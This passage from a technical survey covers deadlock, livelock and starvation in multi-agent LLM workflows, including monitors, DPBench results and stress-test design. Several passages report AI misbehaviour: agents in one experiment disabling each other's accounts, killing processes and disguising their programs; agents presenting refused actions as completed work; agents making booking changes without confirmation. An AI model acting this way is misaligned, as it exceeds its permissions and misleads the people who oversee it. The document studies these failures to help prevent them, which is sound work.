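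| 8 | Developer waits for a verdict | yes |

The monitor accepts every operation, because "finished" is a declared label on the channel from developer to reviewer. The workflow is now stuck, just as it was when the reviewer's own rules made it stop too early, although this time the reviewer followed the protocol.

The monitor also does not enforce lock order. If an agent is allowed to lock both the repository and the build server, the monitor accepts the locks in either order, even though the protocol may depend on a specific order.

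Xia and colleagues blame such step-order deviations for the topology monitor's remaining deadlocks. TLC found no deadlock in the protocol, and the monitor rejects undeclared operations, so a deadlocked run must have deviated from the protocol through operations that the topology permits.

That argument doesn't account for the whole 8.8%. The figure also includes livelocks, which can occur even if every agent follows the verified protocol exactly. The number of livelocks counted depends on some cut-off. In a few of the hardest tasks, the checked model had simpler retries than the simulation, which gives a run another way to reach a state that TLC never explored.

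Even with the mediator performing all the coordination, 4.5% of its runs ended in deadlock or livelock, so some stalls must have a cause other than agents breaking the coordination rules. Without separate counts of deadlock and livelock, nobody can tell how many of the topology monitor's stalls a check on step order would prevent.

### Recording each agent's place in the protocol

The remedy that Xia and colleagues propose is a lightweight program counter for each agent, which they call the most immediate open direction. The counter would track the same labels as TLC's model. At run time, the monitor would accept only the operations possible from the agent's current label, and then move the counter. For the middle part of the developer's protocol, it would need these rules:

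| Developer's position | Operation accepted | Next position |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for review | send "review_request" | Waiting for verdict |
| Waiting for verdict | receive "approved" | Ready to build |
| Waiting for verdict | receive "revise" | Ready to edit |
| Ready to build | send "build" | Waiting for result |
| Waiting for result | receive "passed" | Ready to merge |
| Waiting for result | receive "failed" | Ready to edit |

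In the run above, the developer was waiting for the build result at step 4, so this monitor would have refused "finished". The reviewer could still choose either verdict, because both "approved" and "revise" are possible from the same position.

If every agent has such a counter, and the real locks and queues behave like those in the model, every accepted run stays within $\mathcal{L}$. TLC's result that no reachable state is stuck then applies to the running agents too. Model-checking each agent's protocol separately would miss a deadlock like the two writers', which appears only when both run together.

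### Evidence from systems that enforce step order

Several systems from 2026 already restrict what an agent can do based on where it is in a task, but most cover only a single agent. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) measured the effect of this restriction in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*. An agent managed a ten-step procurement project over 44 turns while a scripted user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished ones again. An episode succeeded only if the agent carried out every eligible step exactly once, apart from repeats the user had ordered, and did nothing else.

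Qwen3-235B, an open model running without step-by-step reasoning, succeeded in 38% of episodes when it had only the conversation. An accurate checklist on every turn raised this to 55%. A one-line instruction derived from the current state, such as "blocked" or "execute now", raised it to 84%. Adding a gate that refused forbidden actions raised it to 98%, although part of that last gain came from counting receipt codes that the agent only quoted while declining a step. When the model reasoned before each turn, it succeeded in 80% of episodes with the conversation alone. Success was 88% with the instruction and 95% with the gate, a difference that was no longer statistically significant.

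TraceFix's prompts are closest to the first of these arrangements, because each agent must infer its place in the protocol from its own history. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a program counter could help even if the runtime only used it to remind each agent of its current step. Whether a reminder is enough depends on the model. When told not to act, or not to redo anything without an order, the smallest of their three models complied 85.4% of the time and the strongest complied every time.

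*Concordat* goes further than refusing wrong calls by offering the model only the tools that are legal at its current step. Its tests used airline customer service, where an agent must get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. Simulated customers pressured the agent by replying "just do it and stop asking". An ordinary agent made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with gpt-4.1. The restricted agent made none, which the design guarantees because the same test for "yes" determines both when the agent can change a booking and whether the change is scored as confirmed.

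The restricted agent's success rate was not significantly different from the ordinary agent's, but limiting the available tools caused problems for some models. With Haiku, the ordinary agent succeeded in 13 runs where the restricted agent failed. In 11 of these, the restricted agent transferred the customer to a human instead of finishing the task. In an early trial, a model treated a result as unreliable because the tool that produced it had disappeared from its list. The remedy was to explain in the prompt that tools appear step by step, and to end each result with a list of available actions.

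Some frameworks can't restrict tools this way. *StateGate* (2026), an open-source framework that compiles stage rules for agents, requires a backend that can withhold tools. Its stated reason is that a restriction written only in the prompt becomes "an ineffective natural-language sentence". There also needs to be a next step after a call is refused. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a policy runtime written in Lean 4, the model can use the feedback to correct a denied call, or the runtime can repair the call and prove that the result is permitted.

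### What a step monitor would still miss

A monitor that blocks wrong steps can't make an agent take the right one, and a single missing message can leave another agent waiting forever. Most of the errors that remained with Zhang and colleagues' gate in place were omissions. They traced the causes of 68 omissions in the runs with Qwen3-235B. In 35 cases the gate's record wrongly marked a step as blocked, in 17 the agent declined a step it had been told to carry out, and in 16 it attempted the step with a wrong code or order number.

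The distinction between safety and liveness explains why no refinement of the monitor removes this limit. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, compile rules about the order of events into automata that check each tool call. One of their example rules is that every trigger must eventually get a response:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{trigger} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{response}),$$

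where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always". Their monitor blocks an action only if no continuation could satisfy the rule any more. After a trigger without a response, some continuation always could, so the rule stays pending and fails only when the session ends. A reviewer who never answers a request gives the monitor nothing to block. Catching that case takes a deadline.

The monitor would also accept any loop that the checked protocol allows. If each of the two writers that release their locks and retry had a program counter, the monitor would accept every round of their livelock.

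A refusal can cause a stall if the agent doesn't notice it. With the smallest model that Zhang and colleagues tested, the agent's replies presented 70 of 86 refused actions as completed work. An agent that treats a refused review request as sent would wait for an answer to a message the reviewer never received. When refusals were reported within the same turn, the replies presented none of 89 as completed work.

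Finally, errors in the model do more harm under strict enforcement. If a designer drops a retry from the PlusCal code so that TLC can finish, a topology monitor still lets the agents retry, but a step monitor would block them. Zhang and colleagues measured a similar effect by corrupting the state that their gate relied on. Success fell from 98% to 72% with about 0.8 errors per episode, and to 6% with about 6.5. With a step monitor, agents might therefore have fewer stalls than with the topology monitor and still finish less work, as happened with the mediator. Xia and colleagues leave experiments separating the two kinds of enforcement to future work.

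### Taking the steps out of the agents' hands

Another way to guarantee step order is to have ordinary code run the protocol and call the language model only for content. ZipperGen, the system described in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, derives a program for each agent from one global script and runs each program in its own thread. The program controls when the agent sends and receives messages, and the model supplies the plan, critique or verdict.

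Even ordinary code must handle messages in the right order. In one of the paper's examples, an orchestrator must read a reviewer's critique before it reads an executor's result. The reviewer and the executor work at the same time, so the result may arrive first. If the orchestrator read it first, the run couldn't finish correctly. ZipperGen avoids this by sending the orchestrator an extra message indicating whether a review will take place, so that the orchestrator's program waits for the right message.

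The guarantee is only that completion stays possible. The proof assumes that loops terminate, and the paper makes no claim about fairness between agents. A script also needs a branch for each possible kind of tool failure. Without one, it could leave work unfinished for the same reason as TraceFix's mediator.

*XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) leaves more to the agents. Its runtime controls which stage may follow which, but agents reason and use tools freely within a stage. An agent's output starts as a proposal, becomes validated after format and rule checks, and can influence later stages only once the runtime commits it. A designer can require a person to approve the output before it is committed, in which case every agent that needs it waits for that person.

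Rules that depend on what another agent has done are harder to enforce than the order of an agent's own steps, because news of those actions takes time to arrive. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) adds such rules to ZipperGen. In its main example, a committer agent may merge a patch only if the tests have passed for that version and it knows of no later failure. The test runner reports a pass and then a regression, but the second report has not arrived when the committer decides. The rule holds for everything the committer can know at that point, so the merge goes ahead.

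A central monitor that read one log of messages in the order they were sent would have detected the failure and blocked the merge. The designer could instead make the committer wait until the test runner reports that it has finished, but the committer would then get stuck if that message never came.

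## Stress-testing agents under contention

A model checker shows which stalls a protocol allows, but not how often real agents run into them. That depends on what the models do when several of them request the same resource at once. An ordinary test may never create that situation, because agents such as the two writers usually start a few minutes apart. A stress test removes this accidental spacing by starting the agents together. It also gives them fewer resources than they request and repeats the run many times, because a stall that happens in one run in ten will probably not appear in the first three.

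*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) stress-tests agents with Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem. Copies of one language model sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. In the default setup, the agents get no protocol and choose one move at a time, whereas in TraceFix's benchmark a model wrote a protocol for this problem in advance and TLC checked it.

### The rules of the table

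An episode lasts up to 30 steps. At each step, a philosopher sees who holds the two nearest forks and chooses one of four actions: grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release, or wait. Anyone who holds two forks at the end of a step eats automatically and puts both down. In simultaneous mode, all the philosophers choose before seeing what the others do, and if two reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered philosopher gets it. In turn-taking mode, they act one after another, and each sees the results of earlier moves.

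The default prompt instructs the agents to avoid deadlock, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly. It also defines deadlock as everyone holding one fork and waiting forever.

Each condition ran for 20 or 30 episodes, which leaves wide margins of error. Hasan and BusiReddyGari report 95% Wilson intervals, a standard choice for rates close to 0 or 1. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ episodes, with $z = 1.96$, the interval is

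$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} .$$

If a workflow deadlocks in 5 of 20 test episodes, the 95% Wilson interval for its true deadlock rate is 11.2% to 46.9%. If it never deadlocks in 20 episodes, the upper limit is still 16.1%, and bringing that limit below 1% takes 381 episodes without a deadlock.

### Results with five agents

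These are the results with five philosophers, the default prompt and no messages:

| Player | Episodes per mode | Deadlock, simultaneous | 95% interval | Meals per 30 steps, simultaneous | Deadlock, turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% | 11.2–46.9 | 13.4 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% | 34.2–74.2 | 13.7 | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% | 48.1–85.5 | 13.1 | 25.0% |
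| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59.1–88.2 | 8.1 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5 | 4.4 | 0% |
| Random legal moves | 30 | 13.3% | 5.3–29.7 | 9.1 | 0% |

In simultaneous mode, every model deadlocked more often than random players, although GPT-5.2's interval overlaps theirs. The deadlock rate is a poor predictor of the number of meals. GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok produced almost the same number, although their deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 70%. The random players deadlocked least but produced fewer meals than any of the three.

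These figures come from the June 2026 version of the paper. Some secondary pages still quote the earlier version, which tested three models, reported deadlock rates of 95–100% in some conditions, and found that messages could make deadlock more likely.

### Why copies of one model collide

Random agents do well at avoiding deadlock because they don't all make the same move. If five identical agents follow a fixed rule based only on what they see, they all make the same first move, because each sees two free forks. If that move is "grab left", all five succeed, because no two share a left fork. Each then holds its left fork and sees that the right one is taken, so they all make the same move again.

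In this setup, none of the philosophers can ever eat. After every step, either all five hold two forks or none of them does, and there aren't enough forks for all five. If the rule is to hold on, they block each other. If the rule is to let go, they all release their forks together and start again, like the two writers who back off in lockstep. The tie-break doesn't help, because identical agents never reach for the same fork.

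*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) illustrates this argument with two identical robots placed midway between two charging bays. Because the robots decide at the same moment and in the same way, they always head for the same bay.

Something has to make the agents differ, and random sampling of the model's output, a number, a role or a head start may be enough. Thinking harder about the other agent is not enough if that agent is a copy. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that an agent that predicts an identical partner only reproduces its own uncertainty. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), telling agents that their partner was another instance of the same model made coordination worse.

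More recent models can do much better, but probably only when their prompts differ. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play one-round games without communication. They scored the best joint result as 1, the worst as −1, and a standard benchmark for uncoordinated play as 0. Most models did fairly well in games that reward matching choices. In games that reward different choices, several open-weight models scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

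Two copies with identical prompts can't reach such a score through reasoning. If each picks the first of two options with probability $p$, they differ with probability

$$2p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2} .$$

GPT-5.6 Luna must therefore have used some difference between the players, perhaps the labels "Player 1" and "Player 2" that the experiment assigns. A team of developer agents also needs distinct numbers or roles, and a rule for using them to decide who goes first.

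Symmetry can also produce livelock. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of ten identical agents had to adjust their guesses together. In most groups running Llama 3.1 8B, the agents guessed too high, all corrected at once, guessed too low, and never broke out of the cycle. Qwen3's reasoning traces often correctly identified the oscillation, but recognising it did not always resolve it.

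### Which changes removed the deadlocks

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the setup for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most, in simultaneous mode:

| Setup | Episodes | Deadlock | 95% interval | Meals per 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 30 | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5 | 4.4 |
| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% | 70.3–94.7 | 4.2 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0–16.1 | 16.7 |
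| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5.0% | 0.9–23.6 | 16.0 |
| Prompt: predict your neighbours | 20 | 5.0% | 0.9–23.6 | 17.6 |
| Prompt: sometimes wait before grabbing | 20 | 0% | 0–16.1 | 8.3 |
| Prompt: fixed order for the two forks | 20 | 0% | 0–16.1 | 22.0 |
| Ten philosophers, default prompt | 30 | 10.0% | 3.5–25.6 | 33.3 |

One round of messages fails for much the same reason as no messages. All five agents announce their plans at once and cannot change them if they match. With three rounds, agents can read the others' plans and revise their own. They followed their announced plans 76.2% of the time, which was enough to avoid deadlock in all 20 episodes. Letting agents remember the last three or five steps had no detectable effect.

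The "predict your neighbours" prompt also includes a hint to consider waiting if everyone is likely to grab at once. The test can't separate the effect of prediction from that of the hint, so the prompt's success isn't clear evidence against the symmetry argument.

The "sometimes wait" prompt removed deadlock, but the agents ate 8.3 meals, fewer than the random players' 9.1. Deadlock rates alone would not distinguish this prompt from the fixed order, which produced more than twice as many meals.

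The drop with ten philosophers is harder to explain. A circular wait at this table has to include everyone, so it becomes rarer as the table grows, and the deadlock rate under random play also fell from 13.3% to zero. But if each agent independently made the grab that leads to deadlock, a 90% rate with five agents would still mean about 81% with ten. Something else must have changed, and a tester shouldn't assume that a larger team is safer.

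### Tests on newer models

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, tested later models under different rules. Five philosophers act in a new random order each round, an episode has only five rounds, and eating is a separate action. Each meal therefore takes three turns, so nobody can eat more than once and the maximum is five meals per episode. An episode stops early if every philosopher holds one fork and waits for the other. The results cover 30 episodes per model:

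| Model | Deadlock | Meals per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.0% | 2.6 | 0.866 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10.0% | 1.9 | 0.848 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0% | 2.2 | 0.676 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 1.4 | 0.454 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 16.7% | 0 | 0.827 |

These rates show that agents still deadlock when they take turns and can see the forks beside them. Whether newer models coordinate better than their predecessors in DPBench remains unclear, because the rules, prompts and episode length all changed.

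The last column combines the measurements in one score. An episode earns 1 point for avoiding deadlock and up to half a point for meals, and loses points for uneven meals and for turns spent thinking. Mistral's agents never ate, yet they scored almost as well as Grok's and far better than GPT-5.4's. They avoided deadlock in most episodes, and because they had no meals, they lost no points for uneven ones.

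A score like this can also be misleading when used for training. Hasan and BusiReddyGari used it to train Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning. The trained model deadlocked in 90.0% of episodes, up from 86.7% before training, and its average number of meals fell from 0.5 to 0.2. A team that tracked only the reward would have had no reason to check the meals. This was a single training run, and the change in reward was not statistically significant, so the result is weak evidence about the training method.

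### What DPBench counts as a deadlock

DPBench flags a deadlock at the end of any step in which every fork is taken and no philosopher holds two. Strictly, this isn't a deadlock, because every philosopher can still release a fork. A neighbour could eat at the next step if only one did so, though all five would be in a livelock if they did so together. The flag records that the agents entered a circular wait, and it remains even if they later escape.

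The rate is still useful for a workflow whose lock tool blocks. An agent waiting inside a blocked call can't release the locks it holds, so the same sequence of lock acquisitions would cause a real deadlock. If the tool returns "busy" instead, a tester would also need to know whether the agents stopped waiting on each other.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari also count an episode as a deadlock if time runs out before every philosopher has eaten a target number of meals. They attribute Claude Opus 4.5's 60% deadlock rate in turn-taking mode to this rule. Claude chose to wait on about 36% of its turns, compared with about 11% for Gemini, and the long standoffs lasted until the final step. A philosopher that keeps choosing to wait may not take a fork even when one is free. This breaks the fairness assumption behind a liveness check, and changing the order of the forks wouldn't fix it. They suggest a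 prompt that discourages waiting.

The rule can't have applied everywhere. In turn-taking mode, the random players have a reported deadlock rate of zero, even though they averaged 1.4 meals per 30 steps, too few for all five to eat even once. The paper's formula for the rate also leaves out episodes that ran out of time. Anyone comparing rates between models would need to recompute them from the logs using one rule.

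DPBench's fairness score has a different weakness. It is based on the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. If philosopher $i$ eats $m_i$ meals and there are $N$ philosophers, the score is

$$\text{fairness} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |m_i - m_j|}{2N \sum_i m_i} .$$

When no agent eats, the fairness score is zero divided by zero, which the benchmark reports as a perfect 1. With a minimal prompt that gave the rules but no goal, all 20 episodes deadlocked with no meals, and the fairness score was 1.000. The same rule also inflates averages across episodes. Llama 4 Maverick with one round of messages deadlocked in 93.3% of episodes and scored 0.944 for fairness, while GPT-5.2, with far more meals and far fewer deadlocks, scored 0.576.

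### An ordering rule that starves two philosophers

The fixed-order prompt had the best result in DPBench, with no deadlocks and 22 meals. Its rule is that even-numbered philosophers take their right fork first and odd-numbered ones take their left fork first. If the first fork isn't available, the philosopher waits. To see what this does, number the forks so that philosopher $i$ has fork $i-1$ on the left and fork $i$ on the right, with fork 4 on philosopher 0's left:

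| Philosopher | First fork | Second fork |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |

A deadlock would require each philosopher to hold only their first fork. That is impossible, because philosophers 0 and 1 have the same first fork, and so do philosophers 2 and 3.

Now suppose that every agent follows the rule perfectly and the lower number wins each tie. The first six steps are:

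| Step | Philosopher 0 | Philosopher 1 | Philosopher 2 | Philosopher 3 | Philosopher 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | takes fork 0 | loses fork 0 | takes fork 2 | loses fork 2 | takes fork 4 |
| 2 | finds fork 4 taken | waits | takes fork 1, **eats** | waits | takes fork 3, **eats** |
| 3 | takes fork 4, **eats** | waits | takes fork 2 | loses fork 2 | loses fork 4 |
| 4 | takes fork 0 | loses fork 0 | takes fork 1, **eats** | waits | takes fork 4 |
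| 5 | finds fork 4 taken | waits | takes fork 2 | loses fork 2 | takes fork 3, **eats** |
| 6 | takes fork 4, **eats** | waits | takes fork 1, **eats** | waits | loses fork 4 |

After step 6, all five forks are free and the cycle restarts. Over 30 steps, philosophers 0 to 4 eat 10, 0, 15, 0 and 10 meals. Because the table has returned to its starting state and the rules are fixed, philosophers 1 and 3 would starve in a run of any length, even though the deadlock rate is zero. If the forks are numbered in the opposite direction around the table, philosophers 2 and 4 starve instead.

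The real agents did not behave as in the idealised run, which has 35 meals (a throughput of 1.167 per step) and a fairness score of 0.543. Their published throughput is 0.733, or 22 meals, and their fairness score is 0.409. Both published values have a margin of error of zero, so all 20 episodes must have ended with the same scores.

Those scores aren't enough to determine whether any philosopher starved. No division of 22 whole meals among five philosophers gives 0.409 under the printed formula, so the software may use a slightly different one. If it rescales the index so that a single eater scores zero, meals of 10, 6, 6, 0 and 0 would give 0.409, but so would 10, 9, 1, 1 and 1, where everyone eats. The released logs contain the state of the table at every step, so counting each philosopher's meals would settle the question. If the time-limit rule applied here, an episode in which two philosophers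 starved would count as a deadlock, although no circular wait is possible.

### How the tie-break decides who waits

The fixed order prevents the circular wait, but the tie-break causes the starvation in the idealised run. Philosopher 3 loses all fifteen contests with philosopher 2 for fork 2. A coin toss would give each philosopher an even chance. UC Santa Barbara's *CS170 Lecture notes -- Dining Philosophers* make the general point that some ways of avoiding deadlock are fairer than others.

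Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, compared five ways to settle such conflicts, using scripted agents instead of language models. In one task, six agents had 24 steps to pass through a doorway and reach their goals. The researchers counted an agent as starved if eight or more of its moves in a row failed, even if it finished later:

| Rule for conflicting moves | Agents that reached their goal | Agents with eight failures in a row |
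|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 31.25% | 68.75% |
| Process requests one at a time | 89.58% | 4.17% |
| Lowest number wins | 91.67% | 7.64% |
| Random tickets | 90.28% | 6.94% |
| Rotating priority | 88.89% | 8.33% |

A rule that refuses every agent treats them all alike, so the same agents can collide again on the next step. In another task, where four agents had to visit a shared centre and return home, this rule prevented all of them from finishing, while all four finished under every other rule.

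"Lowest number wins" starved two philosophers, but it did as well as the random and rotating rules in the doorway test. This is probably because agents who pass the doorway stay at their goals and stop competing with the rest, whereas philosophers 0 and 2 return for another meal as soon as they have eaten. Tests for starvation should therefore give agents repeated work. A biased lock will look harmless if each developer agent merges one change and exits.

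### What to record for each hazard

DPBench's software, as described on PyPI's *DPBench* page, reports four measures: deadlock rate, throughput, fairness, and how often agents do what they announced. None of them counts starved agents. TraceFix's runtime results have a related gap, because they combine deadlock and livelock in one figure. A stress test should keep these records apart:

| Outcome | What to record |
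|---|---|
| Deadlock | Who held what and who waited for whom; whether anyone could still release something; whether the circle broke, and after how long |
| Livelock | Steps and tokens since the last completed piece of work; repeated states; refused, abandoned and repeated work |
| Starvation | Completed work for each agent; each agent's longest wait; how often others got the resource first |
| Time limit reached | A separate count, with the final state and each agent's last actions |

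To test for livelock, the tester first has to define completed work, such as a meal or a merged change. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) instead flags an episode when an agent's repeated tool calls meet a set criterion. This check is easy to automate, but it could flag an agent that is properly polling a slow build, or miss writer and reviewer agents that exchange a slightly different draft each time.

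Stress tests should measure wasted work separately from deadlocks, because agents that avoid locks can end up redoing work after conflicts. In *CoAgent*'s tests under contention, agents that held locks deadlocked 0.81 times per trial and finished 1.04 times as fast as agents working one at a time. Agents that worked without locks and started again after a conflict were slower than agents working one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens. *Position* (2026), which argues that multi-agent systems should prioritise concurrency control, proposes measuring the conflict rate, the share of conflicts that agents resolve, the computation lost to aborted work, and throughput under contention. It also recommends testing agents without concurrency control to see which failures they produce on their own.

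Retries need a full distribution, not just an average. *S-Bus* (2026), which describes a system for sharing state between agents, models the chance of a successful write within $K$ attempts as

$$1 - c^K,$$

where $c$ is the chance of a conflict on each attempt. With 16 agents writing to the same data, $c$ was 0.856. Five attempts, the system's default limit, would then succeed only 54% of the time by this formula, although the paper prints 47%. The limit prevents indefinite waiting, but the other writes fail, so a test has to count them. Real conflicts also come in bursts, which makes long runs of failures more common than the formula predicts.

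No finite test can confirm starvation, so every count of it depends on a cut-off, such as the eight failures in a row that Chen and colleagues used. Testers should state the cut-off and report the waits that fall short of it. *AgentRM* (2026), a paper on managing resources for LLM agents, describes a high-load test with 280 turns. It counted 274 starved turns under first-come, first-served scheduling and none under its own scheduler, but 269 turns under its own scheduler were still delayed by more than 30 seconds.

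Running an idle agent and a random agent through the same scoring also helps. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's reward experiment, a small DeepSeek model produced no tool calls readable by the software, so its philosophers did nothing in any episode. They still received an average reward of 1.0, more than Claude Opus 4.7 earned with 2.6 meals per episode.

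## Coordination failures that pass the structural checks

DPBench's philosophers only compete for forks. Agents that write software, share a budget or order food together fail in more complicated ways, often while every operation is permitted and some agent can always take another step. Some of these failures are stalls, while in others every agent finishes but the result is wrong.

### Pull requests that nobody merged

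Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of 10 to 80 Claude agents that had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted their changes as *pull requests*, which someone had to merge into the main code.

Agents merged a smaller share of pull requests as the groups grew, and the drop was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. Pull requests often conflicted with each other, and the agents then abandoned them. Prompts that assigned roles or put one agent in charge made little difference.

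An abandoned pull request is closer to livelock, since the agents kept producing code that never reached the game. It is not a deadlock, because its author could still resolve the conflict and try again. The workflow would pass a topology check, a search for stuck states, and even a check that completion stays possible. It fails the requirement that every pull request is eventually merged or closed. TLC would find the violation if the model let an agent give up after a conflict, and a running count of opened and merged pull requests would show it within hours.

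The merge rate can also be misleading. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, mainly because the agents hardly touched each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with real work on shared files. The games were poor in every group, so merged pull requests were not a good measure of progress either.

In an early version of the experiment, all the agents started at once, and 18 of 30 created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". They collided because they were identical and made the same choice, like the dining philosophers who all pick up the left fork. TraceFix's validator rejects duplicate names in the declared topology, but it would miss this collision because the agents chose the name at runtime.

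### Three agents migrating one backend

In another experiment, Anthropic asked three copies of one model to migrate the same Python backend, each to a different language. None knew about the others at first. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's Unix accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguised their own programs as another agent's.

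Each model played 120 four-hour episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although Mythos-class agents often locked the others out first.

An episode that never settles is a livelock. When one agent locks out another, the result resembles starvation, but a fair scheduler can't help the locked-out agent because it has no steps left to take. A truce leaves the migrations unfinished, but it may be the best available outcome. In many of these episodes, the agents removed their malicious code and asked a human to intervene.

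A search for stuck states would miss the livelock, and a liveness check would catch it only with the right property. Let $\ell$ be the backend's current language, and suppose the three targets are Rust, Go and TypeScript. One way to state the goal is

$$\mathbf{F}(\ell = \text{Rust}) \wedge \mathbf{F}(\ell = \text{Go}) \wedge \mathbf{F}(\ell = \text{TypeScript}).$$

This requires each migration to succeed at some moment, so an endless cycle through the three languages satisfies it. The users presumably want their migrations to last. For the first migration, that requirement is $\mathbf{FG}(\ell = \text{Rust})$, which means that from some point on, the language is always Rust. No execution can satisfy two such requirements at once, so a model checker would return a counterexample for every possible protocol. Reordering the steps can't fix this because the instructions themselves conflict.

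To run that check, someone would have to see all three instructions together. The risk is easier to spot in the topology, which would show three agents with permission to replace the same backend.

A lock would stop the agents from deploying at the same time, but not from replacing each other's work. Each agent would take the lock, migrate the backend and report success, but two of the three users would end up with the wrong backend. The lock would also need protection from the agents, because TraceFix's topology monitor inspects messages and lock requests and would not detect a shell command that kills another agent's process.

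### Agents that stop taking part

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each serve a different user but draw on one shared resource. They compared teams of these agents with a *coordinator*, a single agent that serves every user. The teams in this table could exchange messages:

| Environment | What the score measures | Coordinator, Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 | Team, Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 |
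|---|---|---|---|
| Shared token budget | Share of the best possible job value | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Merge queue | Share of the best possible release value | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |
| Group orders and bookings | Orders that honour one user's request | 88% / 75% | 44% / 37% |

The largest teams in the token-budget environment mostly stopped acting. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever attempted an action fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. In 96% of sixteen-agent episodes with GPT-5.6-terra, no agent attempted an action in the final third.

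Inaction was costly because the jobs started by themselves. In one four-user scenario, 92 jobs needed 288 million tokens, and the budget was 100 million. At the planned settings, the jobs would use about 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget after

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{320{,}000} \approx 313 \text{ minutes}.$$

Ninety of the jobs needed about 900 minutes each, so they would all stop about a third of the way through. The same budget could have finished all 40 jobs for an executive launch review and left 28 million tokens for others if someone had paused or cancelled the rest early.

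The agents could act at any time and were not waiting for a lock, so this is not a deadlock. They broke the weak fairness assumption behind liveness checks, so a proof that relies on it does not apply to a team in which most agents never act. A stress test can reveal the problem if it counts each agent's actions and is repeated at the intended team size. A deadline also works, such as "the team agrees on an allocation within fifteen minutes".

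Each team size was tested on different scenarios, which weakens the comparison between them. A regression over all the episodes linked the lower scores of larger teams to low participation, late starts and, most of all, tokens used on unfinished jobs, but this does not prove that inaction caused the losses. Large teams can also stay active. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using general tools and a shared database. Those agents shared one goal, whereas each agent in the budget tests served its own user.

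Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own raised scores at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Leads told to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator in teams of four and eight. That comparison favours the lead, because it was told to spend the budget where it did "the most good per token", while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone." In one version, only the lead could change jobs, so if the lead had stopped acting, nobody could have saved the budget.

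The merge queue shows a different problem with shared capacity. Four agents each had a pull request to merge before a release freeze. In one scenario, the tests needed 130 minutes on the only test runner, and the freeze came after 105, so at least one pull request had to miss the release. The queue was first-come, first-served, which prevents starvation if the queue keeps running but does not rank changes by importance. Here the runner's time ran out. The teams' merge order matched the order of value for only 19–49% of pairs, compared with 97–100% for the coordinator. Telling Opus 5 agents the priority order closed the gap, even without a lead.

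### Calls to agents that were no longer running

In the clinic environment, each patient who called had a separate agent. GPT-5.6-terra's agents sometimes returned empty replies. After five in a row, the *harness* (the software that runs the agents) switched the agent off for the rest of the episode. This happened in 118 of 120 episodes in which the agents had no direct messages.

In half of those episodes (60), patients gave their information over several calls. In 36 of these 60, calls to switched-off agents went unanswered. At least 63 of the 1,045 urgent patients called back and reached nobody, and none of these callers got an appointment by the deadline.

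The chain of waiting is the same as in TraceFix's survey-paper workflow, whose data analyst exits while a researcher still needs figures. TLC could find the analyst's early exit because it was written into the protocol. But the clinic agents stopped because of a rule in the harness, so a model of the clinic's protocol alone would pass TLC's check.

The designer can catch this kind of stall by giving each agent in the model an extra branch that ends its process at any step. Almost any workflow would then fail the deadlock check, because other agents usually depend on each one. The check's counterexamples show where the workflow needs a timeout or a replacement agent.

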